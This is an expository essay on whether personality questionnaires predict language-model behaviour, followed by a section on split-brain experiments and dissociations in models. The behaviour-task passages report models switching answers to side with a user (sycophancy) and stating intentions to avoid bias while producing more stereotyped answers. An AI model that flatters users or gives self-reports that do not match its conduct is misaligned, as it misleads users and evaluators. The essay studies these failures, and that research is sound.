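Most studies of personality in language models use questionnaires on the Big Five traits rather than the MMPI. The five traits are openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (self-discipline and reliability), extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each statement in these questionnaires openly describes the trait it measures, and the scoring takes the answers more or less at face value. A short form is reprinted in *Evaluation of a coaching workshop*, a study of veterinary nursing students.

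| Trait | Ordinary statement | Reverse-worded statement |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | I have a vivid imagination | I am not interested in abstract ideas |
| Conscientiousness | I get chores done right away | I often forget to put things back in their proper place |
| Extraversion | I am the life of the party | I don't talk a lot |
| Agreeableness | I sympathise with others' feelings | I am not interested in other people's problems |
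| Neuroticism | I have frequent mood swings | I am relaxed most of the time |

Psychologists arrived at the five traits through factor analysis. They assumed that ordinary language has words for the most important differences between people, so they collected ratings on long lists of adjectives, such as "talkative" and "lazy", and looked for groups of adjectives whose ratings rose and fell together. A statement belongs on the extraversion scale if it correlates with the other extraversion statements and only weakly with the other four traits. Hathaway and McKinley used a different method for the MMPI, comparing patients with hospital visitors.

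The respondent usually rates each statement from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) publishes a 50-item questionnaire whose extraversion scale has five ordinary statements and five reverse-worded ones. The scorer flips each reverse-worded answer by subtracting it from 6. If someone gives 4 to "I am the life of the party" and 2 to "I don't talk a lot", the second answer becomes 6 − 2 = 4, and the average is 4. Someone who tends to agree with every statement and gives 5 to both gets 5 and 1, which average 3, the middle of the scale. The reverse-worded statements keep this person from looking extraverted, but a moderately outgoing person can get the same average.

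### Why researchers give the questionnaires to models

In *AI Psychometrics*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024) assume that models acquire something like traits from their training text, which reflects the personalities, values and biases of the many people who wrote it. Such traits could affect what a model writes in later tasks. If questionnaires detected them, a company choosing a model to tutor children could learn a good deal from its answers to 50 statements before reading thousands of conversations.

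The Machine Personality Inventory, presented in 2023 in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, was an early adaptation of Big Five questionnaires for language models. Jiang, Xu and colleagues based it on human personality tests because researchers had no common procedure for assessing how machines behave. They also tried to give models particular personalities by adding short descriptions to the prompt.

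### Eighteen models and thirteen questionnaires

The most thorough attempt to validate the questionnaires for models is *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023). Nature Machine Intelligence published the peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, in 2025. The researchers gave 18 models the 300-item IPIP-NEO, the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI) and 11 questionnaires on related topics such as mood, aggression, values and creativity.

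Correlations require scores that vary, so the researchers varied the prompt. They combined 50 short self-descriptions with five ways of introducing a statement and five ways of presenting the answer options, which made 1,250 versions. One self-description mentioned liking mushroom ravioli and having a job in an animal shelter. The researchers put each statement in a separate prompt and took as the answer the option to which the model gave the highest probability.

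If the scores measure five traits, a model's extraversion score on one inventory should correlate strongly with its extraversion score on the other, and much more weakly with its scores on other traits. The table shows the average of each kind of correlation for some of the models. The last column is calculated from the differences that Serapio-García and colleagues report.

| Model | Instruction-tuned? | Correlation, same trait | Correlation, different traits |
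|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | No | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | Yes | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | Yes | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | Yes | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | No | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Yes | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Yes | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yes | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.90 | 0.42 |

Instruction tuning made the largest difference. Cronbach's alpha for the untuned PaLM 62B ranged from −0.55 to 0.67, while reliability for its tuned version, Flan-PaLM 62B, averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. Among tuned models, larger ones generally did better. Serapio-García and colleagues conclude that personality measurements are reliable and valid for some models under some prompts.

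The last column is a reason for caution because GPT-3.5's scores on different traits correlated at 0.56 on average, whereas the five traits correlate only weakly in people. GPT-4o meets the study's standard even though its scores on different traits correlate at 0.42, because the standard only requires the same-trait correlation to be at least 0.40 higher than the correlation between different traits. One possible explanation for these correlations is that a pleasant-sounding self-description raises the score on every desirable trait.

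The 11 outside measures also provide less support than they seem to. Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness scores correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement and 0.73 with valuing conformity, in line with human studies. But the values scores came from another questionnaire that the same model answered with the same self-description. The correlations show that the model gives compatible answers to related statements, but not that it works conscientiously.

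The researchers could also change the scores with prompts. They wrote the prompts from 104 adjectives, with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely", to set each trait at one of nine levels. In 11 of 12 models, the intended level and the resulting score had a rank correlation of at least 0.80. In one of the 62-billion-parameter models, the prompts changed the other traits, but openness stayed near 3. As with the personas in MindShift, much of this effect could come from the similar wording of the prompts and the questionnaire statements.

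Serapio-García and colleagues also had the most capable models write social media posts under the same kind of prompt, and the posts reflected the intended traits. This is useful to anyone who wants a chatbot with a certain style, but it doesn't show whether a model's score without such a prompt predicts anything about its conduct.

### Agreement with opposite statements

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, examined the answers to individual statements. They compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with about a million people who had taken the 50-item IPIP questionnaire online, and defined a respondent's agree bias as:

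agree bias = average score on ordinary statements − average flipped score on reverse-worded statements

Someone who agrees completely with everything has a bias of 5 − 1 = 4. The human average was close to zero, while GPT-4 had a bias of 0.6 and the other two models 1.5. With a bias of 1.5, the raw answers to statements and their opposites average 3.75, close to "agree", instead of the 3 expected without bias. GPT-4's bias was high but within the human range, above that of 89% of people.

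The second experiment used the BFI-2, a 60-item successor to the BFI. The models answered as 100 personas, and the researchers looked for the five groups of statements that appear in human data. None of the models' answers showed these five groups, whether the statements came in separate prompts or in one conversation. Llama 2's answers fell into two groups when the researchers left out the personas and fixed only its first answer.

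They also measured how well a five-trait model fitted the answers, using an index on which 0.95 counts as acceptable. GPT-4 reached 0.58 at best and Llama 2 only 0.32. Human answers to the 50-item questionnaire also fell short, at 0.71. Still, the gap between people and models is large enough that measurement invariance, which is required for comparing their scores, fails at the first step.

Reliability gave no warning of this. Llama 2 had an alpha of 0.94 when it answered in one conversation, higher than the human value of 0.87. To see how this can happen, suppose that a single dimension, such as how likeable the persona sounds, drives every answer. Suppose also that any two statements correlate at 0.4 after flipping. The BFI-2 has 12 statements per trait, so each scale has an alpha of:

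12 × 0.4 ÷ (1 + 11 × 0.4) = 0.89

All five scales look reliable even though they measure the same thing.

Sühr and colleagues suggest that Serapio-García and colleagues may have got more encouraging results because their 300-item questionnaire was longer, or because the PaLM models were better at simulating a range of people. The two studies also emphasised different checks. A model can rank its personas similarly on two extraversion scales even if its answers to individual items don't form five groups, and Serapio-García and colleagues checked for those groups only in an exploratory analysis.

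Other early critics looked at the answer options. *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023) proposes, as a minimum condition for reliability, that a model's answer should stay the same when the options are reordered. Those who test humans rarely have to worry that moving "very accurate" to the top of the list will lower someone's neuroticism score.

### Card games, stereotypes and moral dilemmas

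None of these checks involves behaviour outside a questionnaire. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 instruction-tuned models the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation, then tested them on tasks adapted from psychology experiments:

- Risk-taking: the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, gaining points for good cards and losing them for bad ones.
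- Stereotyping: the model pairs words such as "good" and "bad" with terms for two social groups, for example names associated with Black and White people.
- Honesty: the model answers factual questions, half of them altered to include invented names, and gives its confidence twice. One score compares its first confidence rating with its accuracy, and another compares the two ratings.
- Sycophancy: the model answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opposing opinion. The researchers record whether it switches to the user's side.

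The researchers ran each task 27 times per model, varying the system prompt, random seed and temperature (the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary). They based their predictions on human studies, which have found, for example, that extraverted people tend to take more risks and that people with good self-regulation tend to stereotype less.

About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Only about 5% should be significant by chance, so the questionnaire scores may be related to behaviour. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the same direction as in humans, and chance would give 50%, so a user who expected an "agreeable" model to behave like an agreeable person would be wrong nearly as often as right. Larger models did somewhat better. Counting all links, significant or not, GPT-4o matched the human direction 68% of the time and Qwen3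 235B 82%, though only the Qwen result was clearly better than chance.

Personas changed models' self-descriptions much more than their behaviour. Han and colleagues used logistic regression to predict from a model's scores whether it had been told to be agreeable. With one prompt wording, the coefficient for self-reported agreeableness was 3.95, so an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of an agreeable persona by about 52. The coefficient for sycophancy was 0.03, which barely changes the odds. Another wording had a significant but small effect on sycophancy.

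Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) report in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* that using prompts to change a model's Big Five traits also changes its results on capability and safety benchmarks. The questionnaire could still be useless for predicting behaviour, because one prompt can affect both a model's answers and its conduct even if neither is a good guide to the other in an ordinary session.

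### Asking about a specific intention

Han and colleagues may have expected too much of the questionnaires. Broad traits predict particular actions poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. In a follow-up, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, much the same group (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) used the Big Five alongside questions based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which concern a person's attitudes and intentions towards one specific action. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47. A Big Five item might be about caution in general, while the corresponding intention item is about turning over cards carefully in this particular game.

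The Big Five predicted the models' behavior no better in this study. The researchers tested 11 models on four tasks with two traits per task, which gave 88 correlations, each from about 54 runs of one model. Only three were significant, and two of those went in the wrong direction. If every true correlation were 0.20, a test of this size would produce about 27 significant results, or about 10 if every one were 0.10. Chance alone would produce four or five. The weak link between the Big Five and human behavior therefore doesn't fully explain the result.

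The specific questions predicted behaviour much better, as long as the model answered them in the same conversation as the task. The table gives the average within-model correlation between answers and behaviour.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Stereotyping | −0.59 | −0.66 |

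The sycophancy result shows how a questionnaire can create the consistency it is supposed to measure. The models' self-descriptions correlated across the two conditions (0.59), but their behaviour did not (−0.02). When the questionnaire was still in the conversation, its wording seems to have cued the models' behaviour. To learn how a model will treat its users, testers have to ask the questions and observe the behaviour in separate conversations.

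When a model stated a stronger intention to avoid bias, its answers were consistently more stereotyped. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as agreement with theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes become more biased. That is a generous reading, since anyone who believed the stated intention would have been misled. A tester who knew about the reversal could still use the stated intention to predict behaviour.

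Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive overall correlation between self-description and behaviour across separate conversations. Qwen 235B, the one promising exception in the 2025 study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models 30 detailed characters to play made their self-descriptions more stable from one conversation to the next but didn't restore the link with behaviour in any of the nine models that had lost it.

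These correlations compare different runs of the same model, whereas a buyer usually wants to compare models. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) made that comparison with 25 models and four traits. The researchers turned questionnaire statements into situations in which the model had to choose what to do, and people checked that each situation matched its statement. A model's self-reported score often failed to predict its rank on the corresponding choices. Because the situations closely followed the statements, the breadth of the traits probably doesn't explain this mismatch.

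### Unanswered items and recognisable profiles

Unstable scores used to be a separate objection. In 2024, *Personality testing of large language models* reported that models' answers had limited stability over time, and *ActTraitBench* (2026) still lists poor repeatability among the reasons to distrust self-reports. But in tests from April 2026, newer models gave much more repeatable answers.

In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 157 statements from seven questionnaires. One was the 50-item Big Five questionnaire, and the others covered moral values, thinking style, utilitarian judgement, excuses for wrongdoing, social dominance and sadistic impulses. Each model responded to every statement five times in English and five times in Chinese, with each statement sent in a separate request.

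The researchers gave each model up to five attempts to produce a usable answer to each item, but 13.3% of the items remained unanswered. The rate ranged from 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 37.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Every model left more items unanswered in English than in Chinese. Kimi K2, for example, left 34.1% unanswered in English and 6.5% in Chinese.

The gaps were concentrated in statements about the self. Models left 27% of the items on emotional stability unanswered, but less than 3.4% of those on dominance or sadistic impulses. This makes sense, because a model can reject cruelty without claiming to have feelings, while a statement about mood swings assumes that it has moods. Shao and colleagues treat the unanswered items as a sign of where human questionnaires don't apply to models, but the category also includes refusals and answers in the wrong format. The researchers limited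 each reply to 32 tokens (words or parts of words), so a model that began with an explanation might have been cut off before choosing an option.

Unanswered items can also distort the scores, because Shao and colleagues average only the remaining answers. Suppose a model gives 5 to all ten extraversion statements, five of which are reverse-worded, so that a 5 counts as 1. Its score is 3. If it leaves two of the reverse-worded statements unanswered, its score rises to (25 + 3) ÷ 8, or 3.5, even though it still gives 5 to every statement it answers.

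The profiles were stable enough to identify the models. Shao and colleagues trained classifiers on four of the five runs and used them to identify the model behind each profile in the fifth. The best classifier was right about 84% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Classifiers that used only the pattern of unanswered items were 67 to 78% accurate. Classifiers trained on one language and tested on the other were at most 78% accurate. Shao and colleagues don't claim to have measured human-like personality, and they say further research is needed to find out when these profiles predict behaviour in other tasks.

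### Evidence that would show prediction

A stable profile can reflect trained answers rather than a trait. If a company trained a model to give one approved answer to each of the 50 statements, the model's scores would be perfectly repeatable and easy to recognise, but they would not show how it treats a rude customer. Ordinary instruction tuning may have a milder version of this effect. Han and colleagues found that the Big Five scores of tuned models varied 40% less than those of untuned ones, and that tuned models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic. The MMPI's validity scales were designed to detect favourable answers like these.

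Reliability does set an upper limit on prediction:

highest possible correlation = √(reliability of questionnaire × reliability of behaviour measure)

If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.95 and a behavioural test has a reliability of 0.30, the highest correlation we can expect between their scores is about 0.53. A weak correlation may therefore result from a noisy behavioural test, so researchers should repeat the behavioural tests as carefully as they repeat the questionnaire.

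A convincing study would record the questionnaire scores first, state which behaviours they should predict and in which direction, and then observe those behaviours in separate conversations. The tasks should share as little wording as possible with the questionnaire, and they should be varied, because a trait is supposed to appear in many situations. If an agreeableness score predicts only whether a model changes its answer to a moral dilemma, it measures sycophancy rather than agreeableness.

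Using several tasks also makes the study practical. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20 between a trait and one task, researchers would need about 194 models, and they would struggle to find that many that aren't variants of one another. If they average the results of k tasks that correlate with one another at c, the expected correlation rises to:

0.20 × √k ÷ √(1 + (k − 1)c)

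With ten tasks that correlate at 0.1, this is 0.46, and about 35 models would be enough. Some should be new models that were not used to choose the questions or tasks.

In St John's College, Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, Serapio-García describes his group's method as a way to test how well an AI evaluation predicts real-world behaviour. By that standard, the 2026 results are poor for the Big Five and mixed for questions about specific intentions. Even when a questionnaire does predict behaviour, a tester has little reason to use it if the model's behaviour on a few sample tasks is a better predictor.

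## Split-brain tests: a disconnection that ordinary testing missed

Observing behaviour avoids the weaknesses of questionnaires, but systems with very different structures can behave alike on almost every task. For example, in the 1940s doctors examined people who had lost much or all of the main connection between their brain hemispheres, and found no consistent deficit. Researchers found striking deficits in the 1960s, when they gave such patients tasks designed to test that connection.

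### Patients who seemed unchanged

The corpus callosum is a large bundle of nerve fibres joining the brain's left and right hemispheres. Miller and Brincat (2025) describe it as the main route for information between the hemispheres, though smaller tracts and deeper parts of the brain carry some too. Epileptic seizures can also spread through it. Around 1940, surgeons began cutting it, partly or completely, in people with severe epilepsy. In some later operations they also cut the anterior commissure, a smaller bundle.

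Akelaitis (1941), in *Psychobiological Studies Following Section of the Corpus Callosum*, reported psychological changes in only two of ten patients, both of whom showed signs of damage to the right hemisphere. He went on to examine more than two dozen patients. According to a doctoral thesis by Johnson (1980), *Interhemispheric Visual Communication in Human Commissurotomy Subjects*, the examinations covered recognition of colours, objects and letters on each side of the visual field, recognition by touch and hearing, skilled movements of each hand, language, depth perception, and learning to draw in a mirror. Akelaitis found nothing he could reliably attribute to the surgery.

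In *Studies on the Corpus Callosum* (1945), Akelaitis described two patients who seemed to do something other than what they intended. He attributed the first case mainly to psychological factors and the second to epilepsy. Neurologists now recognise this kind of conflict as a possible effect of damage to the corpus callosum.

In *Interhemispheric relationships* (1969), Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph Bogen recall how puzzling these results were, because the callosum is so large and central. According to Johnson, some researchers suggested that it only spread seizures or held the brain together.

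Johnson's list doesn't include an IQ test, but Akelaitis may still have given one, so we can't tell from the list whether an IQ test missed the disconnection in the 1940s. *Cognition and Commissurotomy* (LeDoux, Risse and colleagues, 1977) provides better evidence. It reports tests of a 15-year-old boy, D.H., before and after a surgeon cut his whole corpus callosum.

| Score | Before surgery | After surgery |
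|---|---|---|
| WAIS verbal IQ | 97 | 113 |
| WAIS performance IQ (nonverbal subtests) | 86 | 90 |
| WAIS Full Scale IQ | 92 | 103 |
| Wechsler memory quotient | 93 | 108 |

Practice and a large drop in the number of seizures could explain the improvement. No one could tell from the scores that D.H. had lost the largest connection in his brain. But he is an imperfect example of a missed disconnection, because the surgeon had spared the anterior commissure. D.H. could still name letters flashed to either side, so visual information was evidently crossing by another route.

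The case of D.H. also shows the value of testing patients before an operation. In 1974 Dahlia Zaidel and Sperry compared ten other patients with published norms and found poor short-term memory. LeDoux and colleagues objected that nobody knew how good those patients' memories had been before surgery. Comparing patients with norms can reveal an unusual score without showing that the surgery caused it.

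### From cats to people

In an ordinary examination, a patient looks around freely, so both hemispheres see the test materials. Each hemisphere can also pick up clues from what the other does, which researchers call cross-cueing. Johnson adds that well-practised skills may need only one hemisphere, and that many of Akelaitis's patients still had some of their connecting fibres. Only one patient had lost both the corpus callosum and the anterior commissure.

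Ronald Myers and Sperry found a way round these problems in the early 1950s, using cats. Each eye normally sends information to both hemispheres, because some of the fibres cross at a junction called the optic chiasm. Myers and Sperry cut the chiasm so that each eye supplied only the hemisphere on its own side. They then trained the cats to choose between visual patterns using one eye, and found that the cats could also do the task with the other eye. Cats whose callosum had also been cut before training couldn't do the task with the untrained eye. In other experiments, cats and monkeys with divided brains learned opposite choices through their two eyes with no sign of interference.

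Both groups of cats had a cut chiasm and the same training, so the callosum was the likely reason for the difference between them.

Surgeons don't cut the chiasm in people with epilepsy, so covering one eye doesn't isolate a hemisphere. Sperry, Gazzaniga and Bogen instead relied on the fact that when someone looks at a point, visual information from the left of it goes first to the right hemisphere, and information from the right goes first to the left hemisphere. Each hand also connects mainly with the opposite hemisphere, and in most people the left hemisphere controls speech.

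A typical test goes as follows:

1. The patient looks steadily at a dot in the middle of a screen. Without a fixed point, the experimenter wouldn't know which hemisphere had received the picture.
2. A projector flashes a picture a few degrees to one side for a tenth of a second or so. The eyes need about a fifth of a second to start moving towards something new, so the picture has gone before the patient can look at it directly.
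3. In tests of touch, the patient handles an object behind a screen with one hand. This prevents the other hemisphere from seeing the object or feeling it with the other hand.
4. The patient answers either by speaking or with one specified hand. If both hands could search for the matching object, the experimenter couldn't tell which hemisphere had recognised it.
5. The experimenter repeats the test with the sides and types of answer changed. This checks whether the patient has a weak hand, poor sight on one side or trouble with the instructions.

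The experimenter also has to keep clues from passing between the hemispheres. Suppose a green light flashes on the left of the screen, and the patient has to say whether it was red or green. The left hemisphere, which didn't see the light, guesses "red" aloud. The right hemisphere hears the mistake and makes the patient frown. The left hemisphere can feel the frown and change the answer to "green". Accepting only the first answer keeps this clue from affecting the result.

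Gazzaniga, Bogen and Sperry published their main visual results in *Observations on Visual Perception after Disconnexion of the Cerebral Hemispheres in Man* (1965), a study of two patients. The patients could describe what appeared on the right but not what appeared on the left, though they could respond to some things on the left without words, for example by pointing. They also couldn't combine what appeared on the two sides.

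JoVE, which publishes filmed laboratory methods, describes a modern version that compares naming with drawing. Patients accurately name objects shown on the right, but they can't name objects shown on the left and usually report seeing nothing there. Some can still draw the object on the left with their left hand. People with an intact corpus callosum can name and draw objects shown on either side.

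This pattern, success on one task and failure on a closely matched one, is called a dissociation. The patient must have seen the picture to draw it correctly, so poor sight on the left can't explain the failure to name it. Without the drawing, poor sight would have been a good explanation. The instructions and the picture are the same in both tasks, so the failure likely arises on the route from the picture to speech.

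### How much one result can reveal

Naming objects in plain view is a poor test for a split brain because almost everyone can do it. The likelihood ratio expresses how strongly a result favours one kind of system over another:

likelihood ratio = P(result given first kind) ÷ P(result given second kind)

A tester multiplies the prior odds of the first kind by this ratio to get the new odds. Suppose a person is equally likely to have an intact or a split brain, and then passes one of the two items below. The pass rates are invented.

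| Item | Intact brains that pass | Split brains that pass | Ratio after a pass | Chance that the brain is intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an object in plain view | 95% | 94% | 1.01 | 50.3% |
| Name a picture flashed on the left | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 90.5% |

Failing the first item is also weak evidence of a split brain, since 6% of split brains and 5% of intact brains fail it. But 90% of split brains and 5% of intact ones fail the second item, so failing it multiplies the odds that a brain is split by 18.

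A long battery doesn't necessarily help. If results are independent, the logarithms of their likelihood ratios add up. For a person with an intact brain, the average contribution of the first item is:

0.95 × ln(0.95 ÷ 0.94) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 ÷ 0.06) = 0.00094

The figure for the second item is 1.99. The tester would therefore need about 2,100 items of the first kind to learn as much, on average, as from one item of the second kind. Akelaitis could have doubled the length of his examinations without learning much more about the callosum.

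The best questions for telling two kinds of system apart are ones that one kind nearly always passes and the other nearly always fails. An adaptive ability test instead selects questions that a particular test-taker has about an even chance of passing. The developers of the MMPI found items that separated two groups by giving both a large pool of statements, while Sperry and his colleagues could work out theirs from anatomy.

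### Other routes between the hemispheres

Real patients' results are less clear-cut than the invented figures. Johnson tested four split-brain patients 10 to 15 years after their operations. Three could say aloud whether a number flashed on the left was odd or even, or answer similar yes-or-no questions. All four made such judgements as quickly for the left side as for the right. Johnson suggests that such simple information may reach the speaking hemisphere through the midbrain, which the surgeons had not divided.

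Some of the four patients could name much of what appeared on the left, but all four took longer to name things there than on the right, except for faces. People with intact brains were equally fast on both sides, as were patients who still had the splenium, the rear part of the corpus callosum. Response times could therefore reveal a disconnection in someone whose answers were mostly correct.

Two of Johnson's patients had opposite difficulties when pictures appeared on both sides at once. L.B. could name both pictures but couldn't say whether they were the same before naming them. N.G. could match the two but couldn't name the one on the left. This pattern, called a double dissociation, is stronger evidence than a single dissociation, because L.B.'s results alone could mean that comparing is just harder than naming. N.G.'s results make that explanation unlikely, so naming and comparing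 probably depend on different routes.

Johnson proposes that L.B.'s right hemisphere could speak, and that enough information reached N.G.'s left hemisphere to allow a comparison. In general, the patients best at naming were worst at comparing. A tester who used only one of the tasks could mistake some split brains for intact ones, so it is safer to require success on both.

Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the standard account more directly in *Split Brain: Divided Perception but Undivided Consciousness* (2017). They studied two patients whose scans confirmed that the callosum was completely cut. Like earlier patients, they couldn't compare pictures across the two sides of the visual field. But they could tell when something had appeared anywhere in the field, and they could report where and what it was much better than chance. They could respond with either hand or by speaking, whereas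 the standard account predicts that only the left hand can respond to the left side.

Cross-cueing, the midbrain, or each hemisphere's limited control over the hand on its own side might explain part of this. All of these can carry simple information more easily than the details needed for a comparison. The results still make the classic test less informative. If half of split-brain patients could name a picture flashed on the left, a pass would have a likelihood ratio of 1.9 instead of 9.5.

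*Psychologic and neurologic consequences of partial and complete cerebral commissurotomy* reports that different parts of the connecting fibres carry information from different senses. If so, a patient left with only the splenium after partial surgery should have trouble with some tasks and not others. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues tested this prediction in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, a preprint released in 2025. They compared one such patient with three whose callosum was completely cut, using tasks that covered vision, touch, spatial ability and language. The three showed the expected disconnection, while the patient with only the splenium performed as if his callosum were intact.

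Brain scans reported in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* support the same conclusion. According to UC Santa Barbara, a surgeon meant to cut one patient's whole callosum but stopped because an artery was becoming congested, leaving about a centimetre of fibres. One or two unusual patients can't show that everyone would do so well, particularly as the brain may reorganise after surgery. But the findings suggest that some of Akelaitis's patients with partial cuts may have had no disconnection for him to detect.

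### Whether the tests count minds

These experiments show which information can reach which response. Some researchers go further and conclude that the operation leaves two conscious minds in one head. They can point out that each hemisphere may have information the other lacks, and that the right hemisphere can guide a correct drawing while the patient, using speech controlled by the left, denies seeing anything.

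Pinto and colleagues argue that split-brain patients have a single consciousness with divided perception, because their patients could respond to stimuli anywhere in the visual field with any type of response. Corballis (2010) also reports that perception is surprisingly unified across the midline, especially for elementary visual processes.

Both sides must also assume how much information has to be shared for there to be one mind. L.B. could report both pictures but couldn't compare them. This suggests one mind if the standard is what someone can report, but two if a single mind must be able to relate everything it perceives. Measuring L.B.'s answers more precisely can't settle which standard is right. The finding about information holds under either standard, and it is the part that researchers can look for in machines.

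### Dissociations in language models

Researchers already use the idea of dissociation to describe language models. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) separates formal competence, such as correct grammar, from functional competence, which includes using knowledge and reasoning. In people, the brain regions that process language stay largely inactive during mathematics. On this view, a model could write fluent sentences without reasoning well.

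A model that writes well but reasons badly may have a separate mechanism for each, or it may have one mechanism that learned grammar first because every sentence in its training text gave an example of it. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) therefore proposes identifying the mechanisms inside models and checking whether their organisation resembles the brain's.

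*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) starts from the structure instead. It compares language models with people who have aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. Researchers choose a model known to lack some component, predict which tasks it should do worse on, and compare its performance with clinical data. For example, they could compare text-only models with models trained on speech to see whether reading by spelling and reading by sound are separable. This method is closer to the split-brain work because the researcher knows about the missing part before seeing any failures.

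When the structural difference is unknown, researchers can train two versions of a model on the same data, changing only the suspected part, as Myers and Sperry changed only the callosum. They can also train a model further without changing its structure. If the deficit then disappears, the structure must have allowed the ability. If it remains, the cause may be structural, but the training may also have been unsuitable.

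### Vision tests from the clinic

Neuropsychologists have many tests for finding which visual abilities a brain injury has impaired. In *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests*, Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2025) gave 51 vision tests to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Of these tests, 29 came from clinical batteries and 22 from a toolbox based on experimental psychology. Depending on the test, the models had to name a picture, choose the best match for it, judge whether two pictures were the same, or answer a yes-or-no question.

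Tangtartharakul and Storrs gave the models 1,586 images, each in a separate request. Most could not have been in the training data, because the researchers generated them or scanned them from clinical tests that weren't available online. Published norms existed for 24 tests, and 60 people took the other 27 online.

Clinicians usually count a score more than two standard deviations below the average for healthy adults as a significant impairment. GPT-4o and Claude each scored that low on 18 of the 50 tests with suitable norms, and Gemini did on 16. If scores follow a normal curve, a healthy adult would be expected to score that low on about one test in 50.

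Unusually, the models were on average slightly better than people at high-level tests, such as recognising objects, but much worse at low-level tests, such as comparing the lengths or directions of lines, and at mid-level tests, which involve grouping parts into shapes. All three models scored below chance on two tests of matching shapes, one with hidden contours and one with partly covered shapes. They may have been consistently relying on the wrong feature.

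The number of impairments doesn't measure their severity. Healthy adults make few mistakes on many of these tests, so the standard deviation can be very small. If adults averaged 98% with a standard deviation of 2 points (invented figures), a model that scored 93% would count as impaired even though it was nearly always right. The below-chance scores are better evidence of a serious problem.

Many of the tests are also not closely matched. Naming a silhouette and comparing two lines differ in the images, the question and how often something similar appears in training data. The closest to a matched pair is naming shapes and letters shown normally and naming them when they overlap. The models did as well as people on the first, but did badly when shapes overlapped or covered one another. This narrows the problem to separating the shapes, since the models could name them when they were shown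 normally.

The three models had very similar profiles, with correlations above 0.79, so they don't provide a double dissociation among themselves. The reverse pattern occurs in people with one form of visual agnosia, who can copy a drawing accurately but not recognise what it shows. The comparison confirms that object recognition and simple visual judgements can each fail without the other, but it doesn't show which part of the models is responsible.

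Tangtartharakul and Storrs discuss two possible causes. One is that captions rarely mention the relative length or direction of lines, so models get little training in describing them. The other comes from Huang and colleagues, who argued in a 2025 study of open-source models that the part of the model that processes images represents these relations, but the part that writes the answer cannot reliably use them without further training.

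The second explanation sounds like a split brain, since the information is present but doesn't reach the answer. But further training helps the model, which it couldn't do if the connection were missing. The problem is therefore a gap in training, where the model hasn't learned to use a connection it has, at least for the relations that Huang and colleagues studied. Their result may not apply to the three commercial models, whose internal structure is not public.

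Those models date from 2024, and newer ones do somewhat better. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's uneven results on the AIQ Benchmark suggest that progress on one visual task doesn't prove the low-level deficits are gone.

### The "computational split-brain" claim

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, claims that language models have a "computational split-brain syndrome", in which they can explain a procedure but can't reliably carry it out. In the opening example, Claude Sonnet 4 states that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked how to compare decimals, it correctly explains how to line up the decimal points and compare the digits from left to right, and it gets the right answer when it uses the same two numbers as an example.

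Zhang offers three structural reasons:

- A model represents each token by a list of numbers that reflects all the contexts in which the token appeared in training. The digits in "9.11" may therefore bring in associations with software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9.
- The model's attention layers can pick out the numbers and the operation, but its feed-forward layers have to produce the result. Zhang argues that those layers can only approximate exact arithmetic.
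- Models learn by predicting the next token. This teaches them to write instructions and to write answers, but nothing in the training makes the instructions guide the answers.

The first two reasons would explain why a model makes mistakes in arithmetic. Only the third concerns a disconnection, and the example doesn't isolate it. In the split-brain experiments, the patient sees the same picture and only the type of answer changes, whereas explaining how to compare decimals and comparing two particular decimals are different problems. A model might find the explanation easy because it has read hundreds of clear ones, but be misled on the comparison because it has also read many lists of software versions.

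The correct worked example is a better match because it involves the same two numbers. But it also counts against a complete disconnection, since the instructions led to the right answer once the model had written them down. The model takes its own text as input for the next step, much as a split-brain patient's right hemisphere can hear what the left one says aloud.

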